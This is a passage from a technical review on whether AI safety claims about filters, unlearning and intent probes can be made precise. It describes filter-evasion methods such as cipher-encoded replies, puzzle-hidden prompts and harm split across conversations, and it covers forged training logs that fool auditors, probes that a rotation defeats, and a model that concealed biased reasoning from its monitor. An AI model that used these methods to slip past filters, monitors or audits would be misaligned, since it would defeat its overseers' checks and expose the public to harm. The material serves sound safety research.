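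This standard of harm is artificial. Ball and colleagues call it a "harmfulness oracle" and treat it as the true answer to whether an output is harmful, which neither the model nor the filter can consult. Their more realistic example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. But they don't prove that filtering is infeasible for business plans or for laboratory instructions.

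Ball and colleagues' result on prompt filters is closer to current practice. It applies to filters that run significantly faster than the model they protect, such as a small classifier in front of a large model. An attacker can hide a request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't. The proof again uses a specially constructed model, whose behaviour Ball and colleagues admit may be contrived. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain.

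The theorems show that efficient filters fail for some models and some kinds of harm, which is a good reason for caution. But many other models and harms may be easy to filter, so the conclusion that safety can't come from filters outside the model seems too strong. Still, bounded outputs don't guarantee that a practical filter exists, so the developer has to show that an efficient one exists for its own policy.

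### Encoded outputs

Glukhov and colleagues' second argument applies even to short outputs. It starts from the principle that an encrypted version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the recipient can decrypt it. In one of their examples, a user sends "all animals are equal" with every letter shifted by three places. The model replies with the end of George Orwell's sentence, shifted three places in the other direction, so a guard that looks for English sentences would find none.

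If the model can apply any invertible code g to its output when a user asks, and the guard has no information about which codes the user knows, then the guard must permit either every output or none.

To see why, suppose that output a is permitted and output b is forbidden. Let g be the code that swaps a and b and leaves everything else unchanged. A user who knows g reads a as b, and the guard can't rule out that the user knows g. By the principle, a is then forbidden too, which contradicts the assumption. So no such pair of outputs can exist.

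The proof allows codes that would be useless to most attackers. Someone who can write down the code that swaps a and b already has the text of b, so the model reveals at most that b is the answer. Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers usually need a general code that works on texts they haven't seen. A cipher does this, but its output tends to look like gibberish, and a guard could block any text it can't read. Ball and colleagues use locked messages to show that hidden text can also look ordinary, at least in theory.

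The argument also assumes that the guard sees only the output. A guard that also reads the prompt may find the encoding instructions there and use them to decode the output. Glukhov and colleagues say that their encoding result doesn't apply to such guards. They add that a prompt can contain a complicated program, and that a guard may have to run the program to learn what it does.

This is compatible with the earlier result that bounded outputs always allow an exact guard because, as Amer and colleagues explain, the two results use different kinds of policy. Their policy is a fixed set of strings, while in the encoding argument the forbidden set changes with what the recipient can decode. Even a predicate H(x, y) that includes the prompt can't be right for two recipients who read the same reply differently. A developer could make the definition exact again by writing H(x, y, k), where k is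 what the recipient knows, but the developer rarely knows k.

A developer can also enforce rules about the form of text rather than its meaning. *Position* (Glukhov et al., 2024), a later version of the paper, proposes this as a first step towards filters with guarantees. In the strictest version, the developer approves every permitted prompt and reply in advance. This provides a real guarantee but reduces the model to a large lookup table.

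### Harm as an event in the world

If harm depends on the recipient, a developer could define it by what happens after the model replies. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that estimates the probability of statements about the world. Before answering, the system estimates the probability of a specified harmful event if it answers and if it stays silent. It withholds the answer if answering would raise the event's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, by more than a threshold. For example, an answer that raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about 0.69 to the log-odds, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would stay silent.

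An event can be much easier to define than a set of harmful strings. For example, "a person without a licence carries out the restricted procedure within a year" is fairly exact, and an investigator could later find out whether it happened. But the developer needs to know before releasing the text, and so has to rely on a prediction of whether the event will happen.

Bengio and colleagues state their safety result relative to what an ideal reasoner would expect from the available data, and that expectation may be wrong about the actual risk. The result also doesn't cover either mistakes caused by too little data or deliberate misuse of the system, which is the main worry for the restricted procedure.

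### Harm assembled from permitted answers

The predicate H also applies to one reply at a time, while a harmful project may need many. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment to unlock them. Each of its functions can have ordinary uses. If a user requests them in separate conversations, a guard that checks only one conversation at a time may permit every reply.

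In theory, a model with only two permitted outputs can still convey any text over a series of replies, with one output standing for 0 and the other for 1. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that an output filter can give a complete guarantee only if it allows a single output.

In practice, a user who assembles forbidden instructions from permitted replies has to know how to put the replies together. A model that supplies the letters of the alphabet doesn't help anyone write forbidden instructions, because the user would already need to know the instructions to arrange the letters. The danger of a set of permitted replies therefore depends on how much the user learns from them.

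Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, make this the definition of harm. Suppose that an attacker wants the answer to a forbidden question. Let p₀ be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before using the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. They define "impermissible information leakage" as

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

With natural logarithms, an attacker who goes from 10% to 90% has a leakage of 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. One who goes from 0.1% to 0.9% has a leakage of only about 0.02. The ratio p₁ / p₀ is nine in both cases, but the logarithm is multiplied by p₁, which is small for the second attacker because they still have almost no idea which answer is right. An attacker who already knew the answer and learns nothing new has a leakage of zero.

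This definition deals with several of the problems above. The alphabet leaks nothing, and an encrypted reply leaks nothing to someone who can't decrypt it. A hundred harmless-looking answers count as harmful if together they reveal the forbidden answer.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues measured leakage on questions from the WMDP benchmark that a guard had flagged as unsafe. They had a small model, Mistral-7B, question a larger model behind that guard to get the answers. On biology, the average leakage was 0.95 with only related, innocuous-looking questions and 0.43 with a known jailbreak method. Attempts typically had six exchanges, and the guard flagged an average of 0.34 per attempt with the innocuous questions and 1.15 with the jailbreaks. On chemistry, the difference in leakage was smaller and could have been due to chance. A test that counts only forbidden replies would therefore have missed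 much of the leakage.

A safety claim based on leakage takes this form:

For every attacker in a class Φ and every set of k questions: expected leakage ≤ ε.

The expectation is an average over the model's random replies. Φ specifies what attackers might already believe. If the replies are independent given those beliefs, the total leakage is at most the sum of the limits for each reply, so a total limit of 0.5 over 50 replies allows 0.01 for each. If the replies aren't independent, the bound needs an extra term.

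Such a low limit is expensive. Glukhov, Han and colleagues analyse a simple defence that returns the model's reply with probability t and an empty reply otherwise, where

t = (limit per reply) / (largest expected leakage from any single question),

or 1 if this ratio is above 1. If the worst question leaks 0.2 on average and the limit is 0.01, then t = 5%. Wherever the developer uses this defence, the model's expected usefulness also falls to 5% of what it was, because the empty replies help nobody.

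A more selective defence could do better by answering harmless questions in full. But Glukhov, Han and colleagues prove that, under any defence that meets the leakage bound, a legitimate user can learn a lot from a reply only if the user's question differs enough from the attacker's, or if the reply makes an attacker more confident in a harmless answer. A licensed chemist who needs the same fact as the attacker can't get much more of it than the attacker can, unless the developer verifies who the chemist is and applies a weaker bound.

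Leakage is exactly defined once someone has specified the forbidden questions, their harmful answers and the class of attackers. On a multiple-choice test, the harmful answer is the correct option. For the laboratory procedure, the developer has to specify which of the many possible descriptions count as harmful. Checking the bound is also hard because a test with one attacker gives only a lower limit on the worst case, as in a capability evaluation.

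## Whether missing knowledge and harmful intent are definite properties of a model

The danger of a text depends partly on its reader, so a claim that a model's outputs are safe is hard to make exact. Claims about the model's missing knowledge or its intent seem to avoid this difficulty because they concern only the model. A model's weights are a fixed list of numbers. If "lacks hazardous knowledge" or "has no harmful intent" describes a property of the model, those numbers should determine whether it is true.

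If two developers have models with exactly the same weights, any property of the weights belongs to both models or to neither. "This model never learned from hazardous documents" could be true of one model and false of the other, so it doesn't describe a property of the weights.

### The same weights from different data

Training changes the weights in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and computes each one's gradient, which measures how the model's error on that example changes with each weight. It then averages the gradients and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

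Suppose a model has a single weight of 5, and each training step subtracts 0.1 times the average gradient. A batch with gradients 2 and 4 has an average of 3, so the weight becomes 4.7. A batch with gradients 3 and 3 also gives 4.7. If the example with gradient 4 was a hazardous document, no one could tell from the weight of 4.7 whether the training used it.

A real model has billions of weights, and the two averages would have to match for all of them at once. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, show that near matches become common when batches are large, because the average of many examples varies little. Let σ² be the variance of the update from a single example, summed over all weights, and let b be the number of examples in a batch. Then

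P(a batch's average update is at least ε from the mean) ≤ σ² / (bε²).

With σ² = 1, b = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this probability is at most 10%. Two independent batches will both be within 0.1 of the mean, and so within 0.2 of each other, at least 81% of the time.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove a model has unlearned data by examining its weights, because training with or without that data could produce the same weights. The claim that a model never learned from certain data is therefore a claim about how the developer trained it, and an auditor can verify it only by checking the training process.

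### Forged training records

To make training checkable, a developer can log every batch and the weights after every step. An auditor then repeats some steps and measures how far the results are from the logged weights. But a dishonest developer can replace any logged batch that contained a hazardous document with a harmless batch that gives nearly the same update, and leave the logged weights unchanged.

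Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They drew many random batches that didn't contain the example they wanted to hide, and kept the one whose update came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 examples, the weights after the forged step typically differed from the logged weights by about 10^−6. Even when they used only 1,000 of the 60,000 training examples, the difference stayed below 10^−4.

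Whether such a forgery succeeds depends on how much error the auditor accepts. Even a genuine log contains small errors, because computers round numbers and the rounding can change with the order of addition. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) gives 10^−3 as a practical tolerance and reports that forged logs reliably pass at that level.

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured the honest errors and found them much smaller, at most about 10^−6 at standard precision. When a forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest one. In a less precise number format common in AI training, it was still about 100 times as large. An auditor who sets the tolerance by measuring honest errors would therefore catch these forgeries.

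The result is less clear when only one example in a batch needs replacing. In the less precise format, with batches of 100, some of these forgeries had errors no larger than honest ones. A strict tolerance can also reject honest developers. For one network, repeating a step on the same type of processor gave errors of about 10^−8, but using a different type could raise this to 10^−6. The largest network in these experiments had 5.7 million weights, so nobody knows whether the results hold for a large language model.

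Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, give a theoretical reason why forging is hard. They consider all the data points that would reproduce a given update to within ε, and show that under certain assumptions the volume of this set shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2),

where d is the number of dimensions of the data and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d = 100 and r = 2, a tolerance ten times stricter reduces the bound by a factor of 10^49. Random sampling will almost never find such a point. A deliberate search still can, but Dixit and colleagues expect the forged data to look unusual enough for statistical tests to detect.

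A developer could also give the auditor a cryptographic proof of the process. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes a system based on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation ran correctly without revealing its private inputs. The system includes defenses against two published forging methods.

These replies make it more plausible that an auditor can check a training record, but the training history is still not a property of the weights. Someone who downloads only the weights of an open-weight model has no training record to check.

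Another option is to ignore the model's history and compare it with a model trained without the data, which is one of the meanings of absence set out earlier. But retraining involves random choices, so many models could serve as the comparison, and usually nobody has trained any of them. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, propose a test that needs only the released model and the original data. Roughly, the model passes if its outputs reveal almost nothing about whether the inputs came from the data to be kept or from a mixture that also includes the data to be forgotten.

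Two identical models would always get the same result on this test, so it measures a property of the weights, relative to a dataset. However, it checks only for what the forgotten data adds to the remaining data. If the remaining documents also contain a hazardous fact, the model could pass and still retain it.

### Hazardous knowledge without hazardous documents

A model can learn a fact that no training document states. In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model on documents that gave only the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it, without seeing the distances in its prompt or writing out any reasoning. The researchers found this ability unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complex structures.

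*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could use facts it had first learned about fictitious chatbots, such as how each one behaves, to infer which chatbot had produced example replies in its training data. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability.

These tasks are much simpler than working out a restricted laboratory procedure from harmless chemistry papers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from training data that has passed a realistic filter. But the experiments show that a model can still know a fact that was left out of its training data, and the gap between missing data and missing knowledge may grow as models get better at inference.

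Suppose a developer removes every document that describes the procedure and trains a model on the rest. People judge whether another model has forgotten the documents by comparing it with this one, so this model passes by definition. But if it has inferred the procedure from other papers, its outputs can still teach the procedure to a stranger.

The developer could remove the other papers too, but each may be harmless alone, and the developer would need to know which combinations reveal the procedure. "Hazardous data" would then mean any data from which some model could infer the procedure, and the data that qualified would change whenever models improved.

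A model may have been trained on a document describing a hazardous procedure only once, among trillions of words, and retained nothing useful from it. This model would fail a safety standard based on its training data, even though no attacker could get the procedure out of it.

### What the recovery-cost definition gains

A developer can avoid the training history altogether by defining absence in terms of recovery cost. Let R(w) be the lowest cost at which anyone could get a model with weights w to reach a specified score on a specified test. The claim is then

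R(w) > B,

where B is the attacker's budget. Two identical models have the same recovery cost, whatever their logs show. It also doesn't matter whether a model read the procedure in one document or inferred it from fifty.

The definition also allows for the fact that a model's missing knowledge can always be restored. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers of open-weight models can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". A recovery-cost claim quantifies how onerous it is. Safes are similarly rated by how long they resist a burglar with specified tools.

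The claim that recovering the missing knowledge costs more than B depends on facts outside the model. Suppose that restoring the procedure takes $1,000 of computing time and a collection of papers that would cost $20,000 to assemble. Recovery costs $1,000 for an attacker who already has the papers and $21,000 for one who doesn't. If B is $5,000, the claim is false for the first attacker and true for the second, although the weights are the same. The claim could also become false without any change to the model if computing got cheaper or someone published the collection. A precise claim therefore has to include what the attacker starts with and the date for which it holds.

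Measuring an attacker's effort in training steps instead of money removes the effect of changing prices. But attackers can still reduce the number of steps by improving their training methods, and a developer can't easily tell from that number whether a terrorist group has the resources to do the training.

The amount of training needed to recover knowledge doesn't by itself show whether the knowledge was hidden or missing, but comparing it with the amount needed by a model that never had the knowledge can help. If that model needs 10,000 steps to learn the procedure and an unlearned model needs 200, the unlearned model has probably kept something that makes relearning easier. If both need 200 steps, the unlearned model's weights may contain no trace of the procedure. A developer who wants to claim that the knowledge is gone therefore needs both figures, but the comparison model usually doesn't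 exist.

### Recognising harm and intending it

If a model refuses to explain the restricted procedure but explains ordinary chemistry, its activations must contain something that distinguishes the two requests, even if it is only a crude sign such as an alarming word. Without that difference, the model would refuse both or help with both. A developer's claim that nothing in the model represents harm would therefore be false for a model that refuses correctly, though it could be true for one that helps with every request.

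Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for this distinction in three small chat models. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the reply. At each point, they compared the typical cases with two unusual groups: harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

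At the end of the request, the activations mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, even when the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the prompt, they mainly reflected whether the model would refuse. In one of the models, the directions for harmfulness and refusal were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction.

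To test whether the directions play different roles, the researchers added a question to each request, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The model normally answered "No" for harmless requests, but it began to answer "Certainly" when the researchers pushed its activations in the harmfulness direction. It generally kept answering "No" when they used the refusal direction instead. The harmfulness direction therefore seems to affect the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction mostly affects whether the reply sounds like a refusal.

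Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on up to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The models then started to help with new harmful requests, but their activations at the end of those requests hardly changed. A probe for harmfulness would therefore give nearly the same reading for the original model, which refuses, and the fine-tuned model, which complies.

A better sign of intent might be a high harmfulness reading together with a low refusal reading, because the model would then recognise the harm and help anyway. Zhao and colleagues found this combination for many of the harmful requests that one of the models accepted. The combination still doesn't show that the model wants the harm to happen, since the model may just be following instructions. It also doesn't cover sabotage such as the incomplete safety checklist, where the request is harmless and the model plans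 the harm itself.

### Missing labels for intent

To train or test a probe for intent, researchers need examples in which they know whether the model has the intent. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that such examples don't yet exist for strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve a goal.

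A model may give a misleading reply out of habit, without intending to deceive. Similarly, a dog that whines at the door because it wants to go into the garden may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about a model that was rewarded for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities and penalised for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically, and the monitor did not catch this. The model might plan this each time, or it might have learned a habit of describing some nationalities more harshly.

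Researchers can tell a strategy from a reflex only by finding out what the model would do in other situations. For example, a dog that stops whining when its owner is clearly sceptical is more likely to be tracking what the owner thinks than one that keeps whining. Strategic intent is therefore partly a fact about how a model would respond to many prompts, so a single activation vector isn't enough to establish it.

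A model that says something false may also be playing a character. One benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. The benchmark would label Gemini 2.5 Pro's false reassurance as dishonest, but Gemini wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and voice. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Gemini may not have been trying to deceive, just as a novelist who writes a lying character isn't trying to deceive the reader.

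A prompt can even change what a model seems to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop this identity. By contrast, Gemini almost always dropped the characters in the benchmark when someone told it to stop role-playing. If Gemini in some sense believes that it is Qwen, it is mistaken rather than lying when it says so.

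Wrong labels can make a useful probe and a useless one look the same. Suppose researchers label 100 replies as deceptive, but 50 of them are role-play. One probe flags only the 50 cases of real deception, and another flags only the role-play. Both catch 50 of the 100 labelled replies, so their measured recall is the same.

Researchers can look for statements that a model believes are false rather than for intent, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did. Smith and colleagues consider this promising because such examples are easier to produce, but researchers still have to know what the model believes. Researchers can also use a model's written reasoning to label its answers as honest or deceptive, which works when the model states its plan. But this method would label deception as honest when the model doesn't write its plan down, and a probe that only detects written plans could get a perfect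 score.

According to Smith and colleagues, it is difficult at best to say what current models believe and want, and these questions may not have definite answers. If they don't, two competent people with access to every weight, activation and output could still disagree about whether a model intended to deceive, and a claim about that intent would fail the test of precision. They could agree on narrower claims, for example that the model reports success after a tool has reported failure.

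### Identical outputs and different probe readings

Even if everyone agreed on the labels, a fixed probe could give different readings for two models that behave identically. In the earlier probe example, each of the four replies has two activations, (h₁, h₂), and the probe value is h₁ + 2h₂ − 9, with positive values counting as deceptive. Suppose these activations are in the model's last layer and the model computes the score of some output token as 3h₁ + h₂.

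We can build a second model by rotating the layer by 90 degrees, so that the activations (h₁, h₂) become (g₁, g₂) = (−h₂, h₁). We change the weights that produce the layer, and change the formula for the token's score to match, so the score is now −g₁ + 3g₂. For the first deceptive reply, the original model computes 3 × 6 + 4 = 22, and the rotated model computes 4 + 3 × 6 = 22. The same change works for every token and every prompt, so the two models have identical outputs.

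| Reply | Original activations | Rotated activations | Token score in both models | Probe on original | Same probe on rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | 2 | −5 | −11 |
| Honest | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | 12 | −5 | −1 |
| Deceptive | (6, 4) | (−4, 6) | 22 | 5 | −1 |
| Deceptive | (2, 6) | (−6, 2) | 12 | 5 | −11 |

The probe separates honest from deceptive replies perfectly in the original model. In the rotated model, it gives both kinds of reply the same values and flags none of them. The claim "This probe stays at or below zero" is therefore false of the original model and true of the rotated one, although no user could tell the two models apart.

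The claim is still definite, because each model has exact weights and the probe gives exact values. But the claim is about both the information a model stores and the coordinates in which it stores that information, and the choice of coordinates doesn't affect safety.

### What refitting the probe repairs

Someone who knows about the rotation can rotate the probe too. The new probe, −2g₁ + g₂ − 9, gives −5 for both honest replies and 5 for both deceptive ones, as before. Anyone else can train a new probe on labelled replies from the rotated model.

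Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that such a repair always exists at the last layer. If two models give every token the same score on every input, and a few technical conditions hold, an invertible map g turns the last-layer activations of one model into those of the other. It may stretch or shift them as well as rotate them. Any linear probe f on the first model then has an equivalent f′ on the second, with

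f′(h) = f(g⁻¹(h)).

The equivalent probe is also linear and gives every input the same value as the original probe. So if a linear probe can separate honest from deceptive replies at the last layer of one model, a linear probe can also do so at the last layer of the other. The claim that *no* linear probe can separate them is therefore true of both models or of neither.

A developer who refits the probe has to replace "this probe finds nothing" with a claim about whichever probe the refitting produces. That claim must include the rule for choosing the probe. Otherwise, the developer could choose a probe that ignores the activations and always returns −1, and so stays below zero for any model.

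The theorem also covers only the layer from which the model computes its token scores, but many probes read earlier layers. For example, Boxo and colleagues' deception probes worked best about two-thirds of the way through the model. Two models can compute the same outputs in different ways, so there may be no linear map between their internal states at earlier layers. A probe may be able to read a property at an earlier layer of one model that is missing from every corresponding layer of the other.

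Refitting can't correct bad labels either. Lee and Kondor transferred safety probes from one 7-billion-parameter model to another without any labels from the second model, by aligning the parts of the two models' activations that the probes can detect. If an original probe had learned to detect role-play instead of deception, the transferred probe would make the same mistake.

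## What a passed test for missing knowledge shows

Several research groups have taken models that passed a test for missing knowledge and tested them further by rewording the questions, fine-tuning the models or changing their activations. The models then usually showed much of the knowledge they had seemed to lack. Whether this refutes a developer's claim depends on what the developer claimed, and on whether the further testing uncovered old knowledge or taught the model something new.

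In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues attacked models treated with RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with the WMDP benchmark. They recovered most of the capabilities that RMU had supposedly removed, in one case by fine-tuning on only ten examples unrelated to the hazardous topic. Ten such examples can't teach a model biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

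### Uncovering old knowledge or teaching it anew

Most attacks are harder to interpret. If an attacker fine-tunes an unlearned model on biology papers and its score rises from 25% to 60%, the model may have recovered what it once knew, or it may have learned the answers from the papers. Also in 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger published a test that separates these explanations. It works as follows:

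1. Take a set of facts that the original model knows, and apply the unlearning method to all of them.
2. Divide the facts into groups A and B, so that knowing the facts in A doesn't help anyone guess those in B.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on group A only.
4. Test it on group B.

Suppose the original model scored 80% on group B, the unlearned model scores 25%, and fine-tuning on group A raises this to 70%. The fine-tuning text contained none of the facts in B, so the unlearned model must have kept them. Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods this way: RMU, training with incorrect facts, and gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse to make the unwanted text less probable. According to the abstract listed by MATS, a research fellowship programme, fine-tuning recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning.

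That percentage makes the recovery look slightly larger than it is. In the example, guessing alone gives 25% accuracy, which is 31% of the original 80%. Of the 55 points above chance, the attack recovered 45, or 82%, which is still most of what unlearning had removed.

Fine-tuning on group A might also teach the model something about the test, such as a habit of choosing the longest option. A stricter control therefore gives the same fine-tuning to a model that never saw any of the facts:

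retained knowledge = S_B(unlearned model after training on A) − S_B(never-trained model after training on A)

Here S_B is the score on group B. If the never-trained model reaches 30% after the same training, the unlearned model's 70% includes 40 points that must come from retained knowledge. If both reach 70%, the attack shows nothing about what the unlearned model kept.

The control works only if the groups are independent, which is hard to arrange in a subject such as biology, where one fact often follows from several others. Random birthdays are ideal because one can't be inferred from another, and Deeb and Roger used invented pairs of names and birthdays as one of their four datasets. The first version of that dataset mistakenly gave some names more than one birthday. They reported in a correction to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* that they could no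 longer recover the birthdays after fixing this mistake.

The models had learned the birthdays through fine-tuning and the facts in the other datasets during their original training. Deeb and Roger concluded that facts added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove, so a test that relies on them could make an unlearning method look more robust than it is.

Removed knowledge can also be hard to recover only because the unlearning method has damaged the whole model. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) controls for this by stopping every method once it has done a fixed amount of damage to the model's other abilities, then running a fine-tuning attack modelled on Deeb and Roger's.

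### Asking again in other words

An attacker who has only a chat window can't fine-tune the model, but might still bring the knowledge back by prompting alone. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* with facts about 200 fictional authors. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 20 questions and answers about each author, then tried six methods of making it forget some of the authors.

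Two of the methods steer the model by adding to the prompt, without changing the weights. Both did badly even on ordinary questions once the number of authors to forget grew, so the researchers attacked only the four methods that change the weights: NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU. NPO trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely than an unchanged copy of the model would. SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO, and AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers.

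These methods passed a test called Forget Quality, which measures how closely a model's answers about the forgotten authors statistically resemble those of a reference model that was never trained on them. The attack used a second language model to rewrite each of 40 questions about two forgotten authors in eight styles, and to try again when an attempt failed. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and the researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a success.

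| Method | Forget Quality | Attack success, average of eight styles | Success with multiple-choice prompts | Success with fake system instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% | 87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0% | 85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0% | 90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0% | 87.5% |

Without any unlearning, the same attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time. On these figures, unlearning that looked almost perfect on plain questions did little to stop someone who rephrased them.

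The success rates are probably too high. A person who checked ten replies without seeing the judge's scores agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a plausible but wrong answer as a leak. Ten replies are too few to show how much to correct the rates, since the true agreement could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

Some answers are also easy to guess. In the paper's main example, the SimNPO model gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A model trained on nothing about this author might give the same answer because of his surname. Running the attacks on a model that was never trained on the forgotten authors would show how often this happens. Forget Quality already requires such a model as its reference. If that model "leaked" on half of the attacks, the success rates in the table would be much less alarming than if it leaked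 on 5%.

One result suggests that guessing doesn't explain all of the leakage. Easily guessed answers should leak under any unlearning method, but leakage scores for different methods were only weakly correlated, with coefficients between −0.02 and 0.29. This is only modest evidence, because a noisy judge would also weaken the correlations.

Translating the questions into seven other languages, without any attempt at persuasion, produced leaks in 33 of 1,116 cases. This low count doesn't show that translation is harmless, because the test measured leaks by counting words shared with the reference answer, and a correct reply in Japanese script would share few words with an English reference.

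If Deeb and Roger are right that facts from fine-tuning are easier to remove, the fictional authors should have been an easy case for unlearning. So if most of the leaks are real, knowledge from a model's original training may be even harder to suppress. Three of the researchers work at Microsoft, and Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) describes the finding more cautiously, as a gap between looking forgotten and resisting recovery. The evidence supports that description even without the missing comparison.

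### Locating the suppression inside the model

A more direct approach is to find out what unlearning changed. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. They examined individual neurons in publicly available models that other groups had unlearned on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, multiplied by how strongly the neuron fires. Shone and Dunlap concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

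*Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (Infobae, 2026) reports a test of 23 models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions. When the models had to pick an option, their accuracy fell towards chance. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first for most of the questions that the original model had got right.

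The baseline for this measure is uncertain. A model that knows nothing would rank the correct answer first among four options about 25% of the time if all four were equally attractive. But the questions that the original model got right probably include many whose correct answer stands out for a reason other than knowledge, such as its length, so a model that knows nothing could score above 25% on them. The nine remaining models may also still have the knowledge, since they have only done worse on one more test.

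The experiments on the models' internal workings are more convincing. *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that two of the unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, shifted the activations for cybersecurity questions in a common direction. Removing that direction raised the share of questions for which the correct answer came first from 32–47% to 72–84%. A single direction shared by every question can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so the answers must have been elsewhere in the model.

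In some of the models, restoring the original weights of a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons also brought correct answers back. This evidence is slightly weaker, because those weights could have contained some knowledge. However, Infobae reports that restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

The methods that did best on the standard test worked like a backdoor, a hidden response triggered by a particular kind of input. Certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text than they had before unlearning, and the resulting noise disrupted the computation of the answer. With other methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, the model still seemed to compute the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the end. These methods did more damage to the model's handling of other text.

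The way researchers test unlearning may explain why the backdoor-like methods score so well. A developer trains the model to forget a particular set of documents, but the benchmark asks about many facts that those documents don't contain. A method that erased only the facts in the documents would score poorly because the model could still answer the other questions, while a method that disrupts the model whenever it reads anything about cybersecurity would score well. Infobae reports that the researchers suspect a technique that truly erased the information might not do well on today's tests.

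An earlier paper, *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), conflicts with this result on one detail. It found that the accuracy of models' answers closely tracked the accuracy of the probabilities behind them, and took this as a sign that a change of answer format was unlikely to be hiding knowledge. Both results could hold if the disruption spoils a model's choice among lettered options at every stage but leaves its ranking of the full answers mostly intact.

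None of these experiments measured whether the 14 models could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

### The price of teaching a filtered model

A filtered model has little or no old knowledge to uncover, so the question is how much it costs to teach it something new.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) measured this for models that read proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids in the chain. Biologists use such models to estimate, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The team, which includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the available proteins and others on data without viral proteins.

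Filtering worked at first. From the smallest model to the largest, predictions about mutations in non-viral proteins improved by the same amount with or without filtering. On viral proteins, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones (95% confidence interval: 13% to 60%).

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out. Even the largest model caught up with its unfiltered counterpart at predicting viral proteins after 12 to 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor, which would cost $47 to $79. The smaller models took much less time. The researchers did not count the cost of collecting the data, since most of the relevant protein sequences are public.

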